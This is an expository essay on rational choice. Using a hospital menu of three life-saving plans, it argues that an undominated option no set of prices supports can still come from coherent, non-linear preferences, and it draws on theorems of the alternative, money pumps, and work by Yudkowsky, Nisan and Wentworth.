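# Choices that no set of prices supports can still come from coherent preferences

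## Options, prices and what consistent preference means

Many decisions involve several goods, and often no option offers the most of everything. A common way to decide is to put a price on each good, add up what each option is worth at those prices, and take the option with the highest total. Sometimes a person chooses an option that would not have the highest total at any set of prices, even though no other option was plainly better. Writers on rational choice disagree about whether a person who chooses this way has incoherent preferences.

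A hospital must pick one of three plans. Plan A saves ten children and no old people, plan B saves four of each, and plan C saves ten old people and no children. We write these as A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4) and C = (0, 10), with the number of children first. The plans are indivisible, so the hospital cannot run half of A alongside half of C. These three plans are the hospital's option set, or menu. Suppose it picks B.

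### Nothing dominates B

One option dominates another if it has at least as much of every good and more of at least one. If the menu also included a plan D = (4, 3), B would dominate D, because B saves as many children and one more old person. A hospital that picked D would let that person die without saving anyone else.

Neither A nor C dominates B. A saves six more children than B but four fewer old people, and C saves six more old people but four fewer children. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other available option dominates it. Researchers in optimisation also call such an option "efficient" or "non-dominated". All three plans are Pareto-optimal, so the hospital could pick any of them without breaking a rule against dominated options.

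### No prices pick B

A price vector is a list of fixed positive numbers, one per good, used to add up the value of an option. These prices are also called weights. Only their ratio matters, since doubling both prices doubles every total and leaves the plans in the same order. The two prices can therefore be scaled to sum to one, so that a child has weight w and an old person has weight 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1.

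Plan A then scores 10w and plan C scores 10(1 − w). Plan B scores 4w + 4(1 − w), which is 4 for any w. The scores of A and C sum to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and B never has the highest score.

| Weight on a child | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

B beats A when the weight on children is low and beats C when it is high, but it never beats both at the same weight. Alves and Costa (2016), in *Graphical exploration of the weight space in three-objective mixed integer linear programs*, call the set of weights that lead to the same option an "indifference region". A's region runs from one half upwards and C's from one half downwards. Together they cover every possible weight, and B's region is empty. Trying the weights in smaller steps does not recover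 options of this kind, as de Weck and Willcox warn students in lecture slides for an engineering course at MIT.

An option is supported if at least one price vector gives it the highest total on its menu, ties included. A Pareto-optimal option is unsupported if no price vector does this. A and C are supported, and B is unsupported.

B fails because it saves too few of each, not because it is a compromise. If the middle plan saved six of each, it would score 6 at every weight and beat both A and C whenever w was strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. If it saved five of each, it would only just qualify, because it would tie with A and C at w = 0.5 and lose to one of them at any other weight. The dominance test cannot distinguish these cases, since the middle plan is Pareto-optimal at (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 6).

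### The same thing as a picture

The horizontal axis shows how many children survive, and the vertical axis shows how many old people survive. A is at (10, 0) and C is at (0, 10). On the straight line between A and C, the two numbers always add up to ten, and the midpoint is (5, 5). B's numbers add up to eight, so B lies below the line, on the side nearer the origin, where nobody survives.

In the picture, the points with the same total at a given w form a straight line that slopes down to the right, and a larger w makes it steeper. As this line moves outwards from the corner with its slope fixed, the last plan it touches is the best one at those prices. That plan is A or C at every slope, so no prices make B the best.

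A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. The hospital's menu is not convex, because it contains A and C but not (5, 5), which lies on the line between them. A convex menu that contained A and C would also contain (5, 5), which dominates B.

*On Supportedness-Promoting Image Space Transformations in Multiobjective Optimization* (Neussel and Stein, 2025) turns this observation into an exact test. An option on a finite menu lacks supporting weights exactly when some weighted average of the other Pareto-optimal options, such as half of A plus half of C, beats it on every good. The paper allows supporting weights to include zeros, which makes no difference on this menu.

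At any prices, a mix's total is the average of its ingredients' totals, so if the mix outscores B, at least one ingredient must too. This proves the easier half of the result. The other half says that when no mix beats an option on every good, a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two goods) can pass through that option with nothing on the menu beyond it. The slope of that line gives the prices. For the three plans, the mix (5, 5) shows that no prices support B, even though the hospital couldn't pick that mix.

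### Supported and weakly supported

Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, notes that several conflicting definitions of "supported" are in use. Könen and Stiglmayr (2025), in *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, sort out these definitions and find that they sometimes differ even within a single publication. Their main distinction is whether weights may be zero. A Pareto-optimal option is supported if it has the highest total for some set of strictly positive weights. It is weakly supported if it has the highest total for some set of weights, one or more of which may be zero. They call an option "unsupported" only if it fails both tests.

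B fails both. If old people have a price of zero, A beats B by ten to four, and if children have a price of zero, C beats B by the same margin. With two goods and a finite menu, the two notions always coincide. If a Pareto-optimal option is best when old people have a price of zero, it must save the most children and, among the options that save that many children, the most old people. It is therefore still best when old people have a small enough positive price.

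With three goods, the notions differ. If every plan also saves one nurse, the menu becomes (10, 0, 1), (4, 4, 1) and (0, 10, 1). All three plans tie when a nurse has a price of one and everyone else has a price of zero. B then counts as weakly supported, even though the trade-off between children and old people hasn't changed. B still loses whenever either of those groups has a positive price.

Könen and Stiglmayr's example has the same structure, with costs in place of benefits. Four options cost (2, 9, 1), (3, 6, 1), (8, 3, 1) and (6, 5, 1). All four tie if only the third cost counts. The last one is never cheapest at strictly positive weights, because a mix of the second and third options costs (6, 4.2, 1). An observer can't learn how the hospital trades a child against an old person from prices that value both at nothing, which is a good reason to insist on positive prices.

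Another common definition in this literature misclassifies a plan on the hospital's menu. Alves and Costa, among others, describe supported options as the Pareto-optimal ones on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the whole menu. For the three plans, the hull is the triangle ABC. B is a corner of this triangle, so it lies on the boundary and counts as supported, even though no weights make it the best plan.

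We can fix this by enlarging the triangle to include every point that some point of the triangle dominates. B then lies in the interior of the enlarged set, since (5, 5) is above it and to its right. Könen and Stiglmayr state as a theorem that the hull and the enlarged set (the "upper image", in their cost-minimising version) give the same supported options. The three plans, rewritten as costs, are a counterexample. The error doesn't affect the definition by weights, which is safer to use.

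Könen and Stiglmayr report that unsupported options like B typically outnumber supported ones in combinatorial problems, where an option is built from yes-or-no decisions. They add that these options may be reasonable compromises. But they study what an algorithm can find, and whether a sensible agent could want such an option is a separate question about preferences.

### Preferences

An agent prefers one option to another if it ranks the first above the second, and it is indifferent if it ranks them equally. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent. They are transitive if, whenever the agent ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, it also ranks X at least as high as Z.

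A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers and equal numbers for options it ranks equally. A weighted sum of the numbers of children and old people saved is one example, but a utility function doesn't have to follow any particular formula.

Preferences are coherent, in the minimal sense used here, if they are complete and transitive and rank more of every good above less. Many authors add further conditions, usually on lotteries. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. For example, a coin toss between plan A and plan C saves five children and five old people on average, though no single toss saves five of each. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

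The standard argument for transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it began with. Suppose the hospital prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with the right to carry out A. It will pay a small fee to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for B, and another to exchange B for A. It now has what it started with, minus three fees, and a trader could repeat the cycle.

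### Two things that "consistent" can mean

People who call a set of choices consistent may mean either of two properties, and the difference matters for choices like B.

An agent trades at a single fixed rate if one price vector accounts for all its choices. This requires its marginal rate of substitution to stay the same whatever it already has. That is economists' term for the rate at which an agent is only just willing to swap a very small amount of one good for another.

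A hospital that picks B cannot be trading children against old people at a fixed rate. If it were, choosing B over A would mean that four children and four old people are worth at least as much as ten children, so a child is worth at most two-thirds of an old person. By the same calculation, choosing B over C would mean that a child is worth at least one and a half old people, and no price for a child satisfies both conditions.

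The other property is ranking options without cycles like the one in the money pump. It concerns only how the agent ranks whole options, not goods or rates of exchange.

An agent that trades at fixed rates ranks options by their total price, and a ranking by numbers cannot contain a cycle. It is much less obvious whether an agent that wastes nothing and ranks without cycles must also trade at a fixed rate. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a hospital's spending to argue that choosing without waste commits the chooser to consistent prices. The opposing case relies on utility functions that put B first and are not weighted sums.

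Revealed preference is the study of which preferences could have produced an observed set of choices. Here, a hospital chose B from a menu of A, B and C. The proof above shows that no fixed prices for a child and an old person can explain that choice. The remaining question is whether the proof also rules out coherent preferences.

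## The case that efficient choice reveals prices

People who think that efficient choice requires consistent prices argue that an agent whose choices fit no prices is wasteful, because it could have rearranged those choices to get more of one good and no less of any other. Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, makes this argument informally with examples about a hospital and fruit. An exact theorem about trades underlies his examples, and a closely related theorem covers an agent that chooses a whole policy at once.

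### The price of a life

Yudkowsky's hospital example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* comes from a psychology experiment. Robert, a hospital administrator, can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on better equipment and higher salaries. Most subjects were angry with Robert for even considering the question. Yudkowsky points out that better equipment also saves lives, so Robert is choosing between the boy and other patients.

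Yudkowsky then gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a long list of options. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives. The liver costs $1 million and saves one. Hygiene training for nurses costs $10,000 and saves a hundred lives on average. Robert cares only about how many people live, so he values money only for what it buys.

Suppose Robert pays $1 million for the liver, which saves one life, but refuses to pay $100,000 for the dialysis machine, which would save three. He acts as if a life is worth at least $1 million in the first decision and at most about $33,000 in the second, so no single figure fits both. He has also wasted money, because buying the machine instead of the liver would save three people rather than one for $900,000 less.

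It follows that if Robert saves as many people as his budget allows, he must act as if a life had a consistent price. The price need not be unique. He might accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuse every option that costs more than $600,000, with nothing on offer in between, and then any figure in the gap describes him equally well. He need not have a figure in mind either, since Yudkowsky's claim is only about Robert's outward behaviour. (Yudkowsky grants that options too large for the remaining budget can disturb the pattern.)

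The argument is hard to dispute when Robert has a single goal. He wants to save lives, dollars are interchangeable, and a dollar that saves fewer people than it could is wasted. The argument is meant to prove more when Robert has two goals.

Robert might think that one ten-year-old matters as much as five seventy-year-olds. He would then move $100,000 from a programme that saves eight old people to one that saves two children. Six fewer people survive, but Robert no longer wants to save as many people as possible, so a count of survivors can't show that he has wasted anything. Yudkowsky replies by looking at Robert's other decisions. If Robert elsewhere gives up one child to save two old people, his decisions conflict, because moving the $100,000 makes sense only if a child is worth at least four old people, and giving up the child makes sense only if a child is worth at most two.

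Together, these decisions save one more child and six fewer old people than if Robert had left everything alone. If he had moved only $50,000 and left the other programme as it was, he would have saved the same extra child but only four fewer old people instead of six, assuming that half the money had half the effect.

Yudkowsky's general claim is that either a single relative value of a child and an old person fits all of Robert's spending, or Robert could rearrange the spending to save more people in one group without losing any in the other. Yudkowsky extends the claim to fifty-year-olds, and to boys and girls of the same age.

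### Alice's fruit

Yudkowsky restates the point with fruit to avoid the distraction of life and death. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She swaps eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. Written as (apples, oranges), her trades are (−8, +2), (+2, −1) and (+3, −1). Her holdings go from (8, 1) to (0, 3), then to (2, 2), and finally to (5, 1).

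The trades add up to (−3, 0). Alice has lost three apples and gained nothing, so she should have kept the fruit she had.

Suppose an orange is worth r apples to her. Trading eight apples for two oranges makes sense only if r is at least 4. Selling an orange for two apples makes sense only if r is at most 2, and selling one for three apples only if r is at most 3. No value of r meets all these conditions. The table gives the gain or loss on each trade, in apples, at several values of r.

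| Apples per orange | 8 apples for 2 oranges | 1 orange for 2 apples | 1 orange for 3 apples | All three trades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −6 | +1 | +2 | −3 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | +1 | −3 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| 5 | +2 | −3 | −2 | −3 |

Alice buys two oranges and sells two, so her three trades together leave her three apples down, whatever an orange is worth. At every price, therefore, at least one of the trades is a loss.

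Yudkowsky says the same holds for any number of fruits. If Alice values an orange at 2 apples, a plum at 0.5 and a strawberry at 0.1, that explains why she gives four strawberries (0.4 apples) for a plum (0.5) but won't give forty strawberries (4) for an orange and an apple (3). Once every fruit has a price in apples, Yudkowsky replaces the apple with an abstract unit of value, which he calls utility. In the fruit example, a utility function is a weighted sum of goods.

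### The theorem behind the examples

Yudkowsky's examples are not proofs, and in a footnote he describes them as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. Such a theorem does exist for a finite list of trades. Mathematicians call it a theorem of the alternative because exactly one of its two possibilities must hold.

Write each accepted trade as a list of changes, one for each good, and call the trades t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. For a price vector p, let p · t be the value of a trade at those prices, which is each change multiplied by the price of that good, then summed. Exactly one of the following is true:

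- There is a strictly positive price vector p with p · tₖ ≥ 0 for every trade, so that none of the trades is a loss at those prices.
- There are non-negative multiples λ₁, …, λₙ for which λ₁t₁ + … + λₙtₙ is a pure loss, meaning that no good increases and at least one decreases.

Both can't be true. If every trade is worth zero or more at prices p, then so is any sum of non-negative multiples of those trades. But a pure loss is worth less than zero at strictly positive prices, because at least one quantity falls and none rises. Adding each of Alice's trades once gives the pure loss (−3, 0), so no prices fit.

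To show that one of the two must be true, suppose no combination of the trades is a pure loss. Take every result that the agent could reach with non-negative multiples of its trades, and add to each one every basket that contains one unit of goods in total, such as an apple, an orange, or half of each. Call this set S. It is convex, and it contains its boundary because the list of trades is finite. It doesn't contain the point where nothing changes, because a result could cancel out a basket only by taking away exactly what the basket added, and such a result would be a pure loss.

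*Lecture 6* (2026), which covers a closely related result called Farkas' lemma, proves that a hyperplane (a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two goods) can separate any set like S from a point outside it. Here the hyperplane gives a price vector p and a number b above zero such that everything in S is worth more than b at prices p.

These prices have both required properties. The agent can set all the multiples to zero, so a single apple is in S and therefore has a positive price. The same is true of every other good. No accepted trade has a negative value, because if one did, a large enough multiple of it, plus a basket, would be in S and worth less than b.

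If Alice had received five oranges instead of two for her eight apples, some price would have been consistent with all her trades. That trade makes sense if an orange is worth at least 1.6 apples, and her other trades make sense if it is worth at most 2, so any price from 1.6 to 2 apples per orange fits.

When no prices fit, the multiples also show how the agent could have done better. Dividing every multiple by the largest gives each trade a fraction no greater than 1. If the agent could have made every trade in part, it could have avoided the loss by reducing each trade by its fraction. Alice's multiples are all 1, so she should have made none of her trades.

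For Robert's decisions about children and old people, the multiples are one and two. With children written first, (+2, −8) + 2 × (−1, +2) = (0, −4). Dividing the multiples by two gives one half and one, so Robert should have moved half as much money and not given up the child at all. This is the improvement that saved two more old people. Yudkowsky's claim can therefore be stated exactly as follows: if an agent's trades are divisible and no prices fit them, the agent has wasted something.

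The theorem also covers refusals, if we count turning down an offer as accepting the reverse trade. Robert's purchase of the liver was (−$1,000,000, +1 life), and his refusal of the dialysis machine counts as (+$100,000, −3 lives). These add up to (−$900,000, −2 lives), so changing both decisions would save $900,000 and two more lives.

Similar theorems appear in several fields. Nau and McCardle (1991) apply one to bets in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*. Dollars in each possible state of the world replace apples and oranges, and probabilities replace prices. Either some assignment of probabilities gives every accepted bet an expected payoff of zero or more, or an opponent can combine the bets so that the agent loses money whatever happens. Some of these probabilities may be zero, because only a loss in every state counts against the agent. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*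 has the same structure for financial assets. Either a trader can make a riskless profit, or each asset's price is a weighted sum of its possible payoffs.

Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, describes the separating-hyperplane theorem as "where the numbers come from". He sets up a pair of linear programming problems that a user can solve in a spreadsheet by entering the accepted trades. The solution is either a set of numbers that rationalises the trades or a combination of the trades that is a sure loss.

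### What a trader would need

Alice made all three trades, so the record already shows her loss. Exploiting her is harder. After one round she has only five apples and one orange, so nobody can buy eight apples from her again.

A trader could offer the same rates on a smaller amount. Alice gives five apples for 1.25 oranges, then sells back 0.625 of an orange for 1.25 apples and another 0.625 for 1.875 apples. She now has 3.125 apples and one orange. Each round leaves her with five-eighths of the apples she had before, and the trader can repeat this as long as she agrees.

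For this to work, Alice must keep accepting each trade, at whatever scale the trader chooses and whatever she is holding. But she sold oranges when she had three and then two, and she might be more reluctant to sell her last one. If any of these conditions fails and she stops trading, she keeps the rest of her apples.

Nau and McCardle build these conditions into their definitions. They call a bet acceptable if the agent would take any small multiple of it that the opponent chooses, and they assume that the sum of two acceptable bets is also acceptable. They defend this assumption only for bets so small that winning or losing barely changes the agent's wealth, and so doesn't affect which other bets it wants. An agent whose preferences change smoothly with its wealth can meet both conditions for small bets and still be cautious about large ones.

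This defence is reasonable for penny bets, but six lives out of ten is a large change, and rates that hold for tiny swaps may not hold for one that size.

### Convex sets of policies

Another version of the argument needs no trader. *A fungibility theorem* (Nisan, 2013) restates a result from an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong. It considers an agent that chooses one policy from a set of available policies. The agent cares about several values, and each policy yields some amount of each.

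Suppose the attainable combinations of values form a convex set, so that for any two available policies and any proportions, some available policy yields the corresponding weighted average of every value. Then every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ, where vᵢ is the amount of the i-th value and each weight cᵢ is zero or more. At least one weight must be positive, because otherwise every policy would tie.

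The proof uses a separating hyperplane again. Each attainable combination of values is a point, with one axis for each value, and y is the point for the agent's chosen policy. The better region is the set of points that are better than y on every axis. With two values, it lies above and to the right of y. Because the policy is Pareto-optimal, no point in this region is attainable. The attainable set and the better region are both convex and share no points, so a hyperplane can separate them. This means there are numbers c₁, …, cₙ, not all zero, and a threshold such that the sum of a point's coordinates, weighted by these numbers, is at most the threshold for every attainable point and at least the threshold for every better point.

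None of the weights can be negative. The better region goes on forever in the direction of each value, so if a value had a negative weight, points far enough in that direction would have weighted sums below the threshold. The weighted sum of y is at most the threshold because y is attainable, and at least the threshold because the better region contains points as close to y as we like. It therefore equals the threshold, and since no attainable point has a higher weighted sum than that, y has the highest available.

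For example, suppose a hospital can save any combination of x children and y old people with x² + y² ≤ 100, allowing fractions. The attainable set is a quarter of a disc, which is convex. Suppose the hospital picks (6, 8). If a child has a weight of 6 and an old person a weight of 8, this choice scores 36 + 64 = 100. The choice (8, 6) scores 96, (0, 10) scores 80 and (10, 0) scores 60, and no other attainable point reaches 100. The hospital is acting as if a child is worth three-quarters of an old person. If it had picked (8, 6), it would be acting as if a child is worth four-thirds of an old person.

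The same disc shows why some weights may have to be zero. Suppose the hospital picks (10, 0). It could save about 1.4 old people by giving up a tenth of a child, a rate of 14 per child. It could save about 0.45 by giving up a hundredth of a child, or 45 per child, and the rate rises without limit as the sacrifice shrinks. If an old person had any positive price, some of these swaps would be worth making. The only prices that support (10, 0) therefore value an old person at zero, so the option is only weakly supported in the sense used earlier. This can't happen when the attainable set has flat sides and finitely many corners, because every Pareto-optimal point then has strictly positive supporting prices.

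Economists use much the same proof for the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics. The theorem covers allocations of goods in which no consumer can be made better off without making another worse off. Under suitable assumptions, there are market prices at which each consumer, given the right amount of wealth, would buy exactly what the allocation gives them. The main assumption is that consumers have convex preferences, so that a mix of two bundles is at least as good for a consumer as the worse of the two. The total quantities of goods that could make everyone better off then form a convex set. The quantities the economy actually has lie outside this set, and the separating hyperplane gives the prices.

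Nisan describes this as virtually the same theorem with a different interpretation, but one difference matters for the hospital. The market version relies on people's preferences being convex, whereas the Armstrong–Nisan version relies on the set of outcomes the agent can get being convex, and assumes nothing about preferences except that more of each value is better.

### Why an agent might want prices

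Nisan considers a person who cares about many things, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare, the survival of civilisation and the total welfare of mammals, and who has no settled way to trade these off. A policy is a plan for the rest of the person's life, including what to do after each possible observation, and its values are the expected amounts of each thing the person cares about. The set of achievable values is convex because the person can choose between two plans at random. The complete class theorem in statistics has essentially the same proof.

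If the person's current plan maximises no weighted sum of the things they value, some other plan gives more of at least one of them and no less of the rest. When the attainable set is bounded and contains its boundary, at least one such plan cannot be improved on further, and it maximises a weighted sum. The ratio of two weights then works as a price, such as the number of dollars an hour of the person's time is worth.

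This is a stronger case for prices than one that starts from axioms. According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility. Nisan observes that the theorem offers no guidance to a person who breaks the axioms. They could reply that they don't care about the axioms. They would find it much harder to say that they don't care about getting more welfare for their family without giving up anything else.

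One of Nisan's practical conclusions is that people have good reason not to split their donations among charities. If a donor's utility is a fixed weighted sum, and each charity turns an extra dollar into a fixed amount of good, then the charity that does the most good per dollar should receive every dollar. A donor who splits the money must think that these rates change as the money goes in, or else is doing less good than the same money could do.

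The theorem doesn't specify which weights the person should use. Several commenters stressed this, including Wei Dai, who objected that a different set of options may call for different weights. But the conclusion holds for a single convex set.

### Resources as a measuring stick

Some readers of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* raised a different objection. If a utility function can depend on the complete history of the world, then any behaviour maximises some utility function. A rock, for example, maximises one that gives the highest score to histories in which the rock lies still. On this view, we learn nothing about an agent by finding out that it maximises utility.

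John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, replies that the claim has content once an observer chooses a resource to serve as a "measuring stick" for utility. Money is the usual example. More of the resource must be better, all else equal, and amounts of it must add up, as distances along a straight line do.

Wentworth gives the example of someone who spends three dollars to change a pizza topping from anchovy to pepperoni, then to mushroom, then back to anchovy. Either this person has no utility function over toppings, or they don't prefer more money with the same topping. They might have a utility function over something else, such as the history of their topping changes. But an observer who knows that the person wants money can rule out a utility function over toppings, and couldn't have done so without the money.

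This makes prices attractive to anyone who studies an unfamiliar system. A biologist can't ask a cell about its preferences but can measure how much energy it uses. Suppose a system will give up at most three units of energy to get from state X to state Y, and at most five more to get from Y to Z. If energy puts all the system's preferences on a single scale, the system should give up at most eight units to get from X to Z. An observer can test this without a theory of what happens inside the system.

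The system doesn't have to value the resource for its own sake, any more than Robert values dollars. Money and energy are useful for so many purposes that systems with very different goals have reason not to waste them. Wentworth adds that wasteful systems will have less influence on the world, so this method should tend to suit the systems that observers most want to understand. Nau also gives money a central role, both in putting precise numbers on preferences and in setting a simple standard of rationality, which is not to throw money away.

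Wentworth gives an intuitive argument that links wasted resources to lost influence, but he leaves open the hard problem of how to identify resources in general. In a simulated world with strange physics, for example, an observer wouldn't know in advance which things count as resources.

A further difficulty arises when the goods at stake are ends in themselves. Dollars add up because a budget is a sum, and it makes no difference to Robert which dollar pays for which machine. The numbers of children and old people saved also add up, but their value to the hospital may not add up at constant rates. An observer who measures the value of saving old people by the number of children saved assumes that it does.

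### Where missing prices turn into waste

The hospital's choice of B = (4, 4) over A = (10, 0) and C = (0, 10) is a good test of the argument. Choosing B over A is like accepting the trade (−6, +4), and choosing B over C is like accepting (+4, −6). The two trades add up to (−2, −2), a pure loss of the kind the theorem of the alternative guarantees when no prices fit the choices.

But the hospital made one choice from three plans. It never carried out the two trades in a row, so it hasn't lost two children and two old people. Nor could it have made both trades with these plans, because moving from A to B would leave it with four old people saved, and the other trade would require it to give up six.

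The sum becomes a real loss only if the hospital is in a position to make both trades. Suppose it could save ten children and ten old people. The trades would take it from (10, 10) to (4, 14) and then to (8, 8), which is two fewer of each. A hospital that accepted both would clearly have wasted lives. But it might not accept both, because choosing B over A shows only that it will give up six children for four old people when otherwise no old people would survive. At (10, 10), ten old people already survive. The loss follows only if the hospital's willingness to trade is the same wherever it starts.

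If the menu were convex, the hospital could reverse half of each trade and move from B to the mix (5, 5), which dominates B. Picking B would then be a waste whatever the hospital's utility function, as long as it prefers more survivors in each group, and we could conclude this without knowing anything about other situations. The proof of the Armstrong–Nisan theorem uses convexity at this point. Nothing on the hospital's actual menu is better than B for both groups, but A and C lie on either side of the region that is, and no straight line through B can separate both of them from that region.

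So an agent whose choices no prices support is wasting something if it could have chosen the mixes, or if it will repeat and rescale its trades from any starting point. Choosing B from three indivisible plans doesn't show that either condition holds. Nau describes state-preference theory, which drops the second assumption. It keeps essentially the same axioms as the standard theory of betting, except for the one that lets an observer extrapolate linearly from the bets an agent accepts. Agents in this theory still have definite rates at which they will make small bets, but those rates can change with what they already hold.

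## The case that a choice without supporting prices can be coherent

A hospital can rank plan B first if the rate at which it trades off children against old people depends on how many of each it already saves. Suppose its utility function is u(x, y) = √x + √y, where x is the number of children saved and y is the number of old people saved. Plan B = (4, 4) scores 2 + 2 = 4, while plan A = (10, 0) and plan C = (0, 10) each score √10, or about 3.16, so the hospital picks B.

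### A ranking that puts B first

These preferences are coherent in the minimal sense. Every plan has a score, so the hospital can compare any two plans, and a ranking by scores can't contain a cycle. Saving more people in one group raises the score if no fewer are saved in the other.

The square roots make each extra child count for less than the one before. The first child adds 1 to the score, the second adds 0.41, the third 0.32, the fourth 0.27 and the tenth only 0.16. A hospital that has saved four children and nobody else would gain 1.16 by saving six more children, but 2 by saving four old people. Someone might value lives this way because they think a hospital shouldn't abandon a whole group of patients. That view may be wrong, but it isn't contradictory.

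B is therefore a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, that if no relative value of a child and an old person fits Robert's choices, Robert could save more people in one group without saving fewer in the other. No relative value fits the choice of B, and no plan on the menu improves on B in this way. Yudkowsky warns about very large options when he discusses the case where Robert's only goal is to save lives, but he doesn't repeat the warning for the case with two groups.

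The broader claim in the essay's title still holds, because this hospital has a consistent utility function. Yudkowsky himself says that five million dollars needn't be worth five times as much to a person as one million. The mistake is to infer from a consistent utility function that each good has a fixed price.

### Every undominated option on a finite menu

This utility function doesn't rank every unsupported option first. If the middle plan saved only two of each, it would score 2.83, less than A and C, although it would still be Pareto-optimal. A hospital that picked it would need a different utility function, and a suitable one always exists when the menu is finite.

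Let B be any Pareto-optimal option on a finite menu, and let Bᵢ be the amount of good i that it offers. For any bundle of goods z, define

u(z) = minᵢ (zᵢ − Bᵢ) + ε · Σᵢ (zᵢ − Bᵢ),

where ε is a small positive number. The first term is the difference between z and B on the good where z compares worst. The second term adds up the differences on all the goods and gives the total a little weight.

B scores 0 because it doesn't differ from itself. Every other option on the menu has less of at least one good than B does, since otherwise it would dominate B or be the same bundle. Its first term is therefore negative. Its second term might be positive, but a small enough ε keeps the total score below 0. Because there are finitely many options, one ε can be small enough for all of them, and B is then the unique best option.

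Plan A differs from plan B by (6, −4), so the smallest difference is −4 and the differences sum to 2. With ε = 0.1, A's score is −4 + 0.1 × 2 = −3.8. Plan C has the same score by symmetry, and B scores 0, so B wins. B also wins for any other positive ε below 2.

This utility function always increases when the agent gets more of a good, because an extra amount δ of one good can't lower the first term and raises the second by εδ. The function is also concave, because the minimum of several linear functions is concave and adding another linear function keeps it concave. Concavity means that the utility of a mix of two bundles is at least the same mix of their utilities, so the agent never ranks a mix below the worse of the two bundles.

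In economics, a Leontief utility function depends only on the smallest weighted amount among the goods. Optimisation researchers use the same idea under the name Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) scoring. *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues, 2024) uses it to recover any Pareto-optimal option that is at least as good as some reference level on every good, provided that another feasible option is strictly better than that level on all of them. The paper's general framework assumes convex problems, where ordinary weighted sums already do well, but its proof for the Leontief function doesn't use convexity.

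We divide each good by the amount the chosen option offers above the reference level, and an option's score is its smallest result. If the reference level is that nobody survives, we divide the number of people saved in each group by four. B then scores min(1, 1) = 1, A scores min(2.5, 0) = 0, and C also scores 0. To score more than 1, a plan would have to save more than four people in each group, so it would dominate B.

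The minimum isn't enough on its own, because a plan that saved four children and five old people would also score 1. A hospital that used only the minimum would be indifferent between that plan and B, and might let an old person die without saving anyone else. The ε term prevents this. The product xy, a simple Cobb–Douglas function, has a similar fault when a plan saves nobody in one group. B still scores highest, but A scores 0, the same as a plan that saves nobody at all. The sum of square roots has neither fault.

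Lampariello and colleagues also prove the converse. If a utility function increases in every good, the option that maximises it is Pareto-optimal, because any option that dominated it would have higher utility. So the Pareto-optimal options on a finite menu are exactly those that some coherent agent would pick. A single undominated choice therefore can't show that an agent's preferences are incoherent.

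Coherence still rules out some choices here. Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that it rules out nothing when utility functions are defined over complete histories of the world, but the utility functions here depend only on how many people survive in each group, and they always increase with both numbers. A hospital with such a function would never pick (4, 3) when B is available. These restrictions are assumptions about what the hospital cares about, and they don't fix a rate at which it trades one group against the other.

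A more reasonable complaint is that the ε function is contrived, since its formula refers to B. With ε = 0.1, a hospital at B would let one more child die only if this saved at least eleven more old people, and it would be just as reluctant to let an old person die. Few people have preferences like these, but preferences don't have to be moderate to be coherent. If the middle plan saved one child and one old person, a coherent hospital could still pick it over A and C, and save two people instead of ten, though we could criticise its values.

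### Infinite menus

When a menu is infinite, the limits on ε may approach zero, so that no positive ε is below all of them. Geoffrion's 1968 notion of proper efficiency rules this out. As Neussel and Stein state it, an option B is properly efficient if there is a number K such that whenever another option beats B on one good, it is worse than B on some other good, and the gain is at most K times that loss.

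Suppose there are n goods, and let m be the largest amount by which an option z falls short of B on any good. Then z can exceed B on at most n − 1 goods, by at most Km each. The differences therefore sum to less than (n − 1)Km, so any positive ε up to 1/((n − 1)K) keeps z's score below 0. This bound doesn't depend on the number of options.

The condition fails on the earlier quarter-disc menu, x² + y² ≤ 100. At (10, 0), the number of old people the hospital could save per child sacrificed grows without limit as the sacrifice shrinks, so no K is large enough. No concave utility function that increases in both goods has its maximum on this menu at (10, 0). But x + y²/40, which increases in both goods and isn't concave, does. It equals 10 there and less than 10 at every other available point.

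A cruder function works for any Pareto-optimal option B on any menu. It starts with a score that increases in every good and always lies between 0 and 1, then adds 1 for every bundle that has at least as much as B of each good. On the menu, only B gets the extra point, so B scores highest. The new score still increases in every good, although it jumps where the extra point is added. An infinite menu can therefore force the agent to give up concavity or continuity, but not coherence in the minimal sense.

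### Why a trader can't pump this agent

The money-pump argument doesn't work against a hospital like this. The hospital accepts a swap only if everything it would have afterward, including money, gives it at least as much utility as everything it had before. So no series of swaps can leave it with less utility than it started with.

A money pump would have to leave the hospital with less of something and no more of anything else. Since utility increases in every good, the final holding would have less utility than the original, so no series of acceptable swaps can lead to that holding. The proof doesn't use prices, so it covers an agent with nonlinear utility as well as one that trades at fixed rates.

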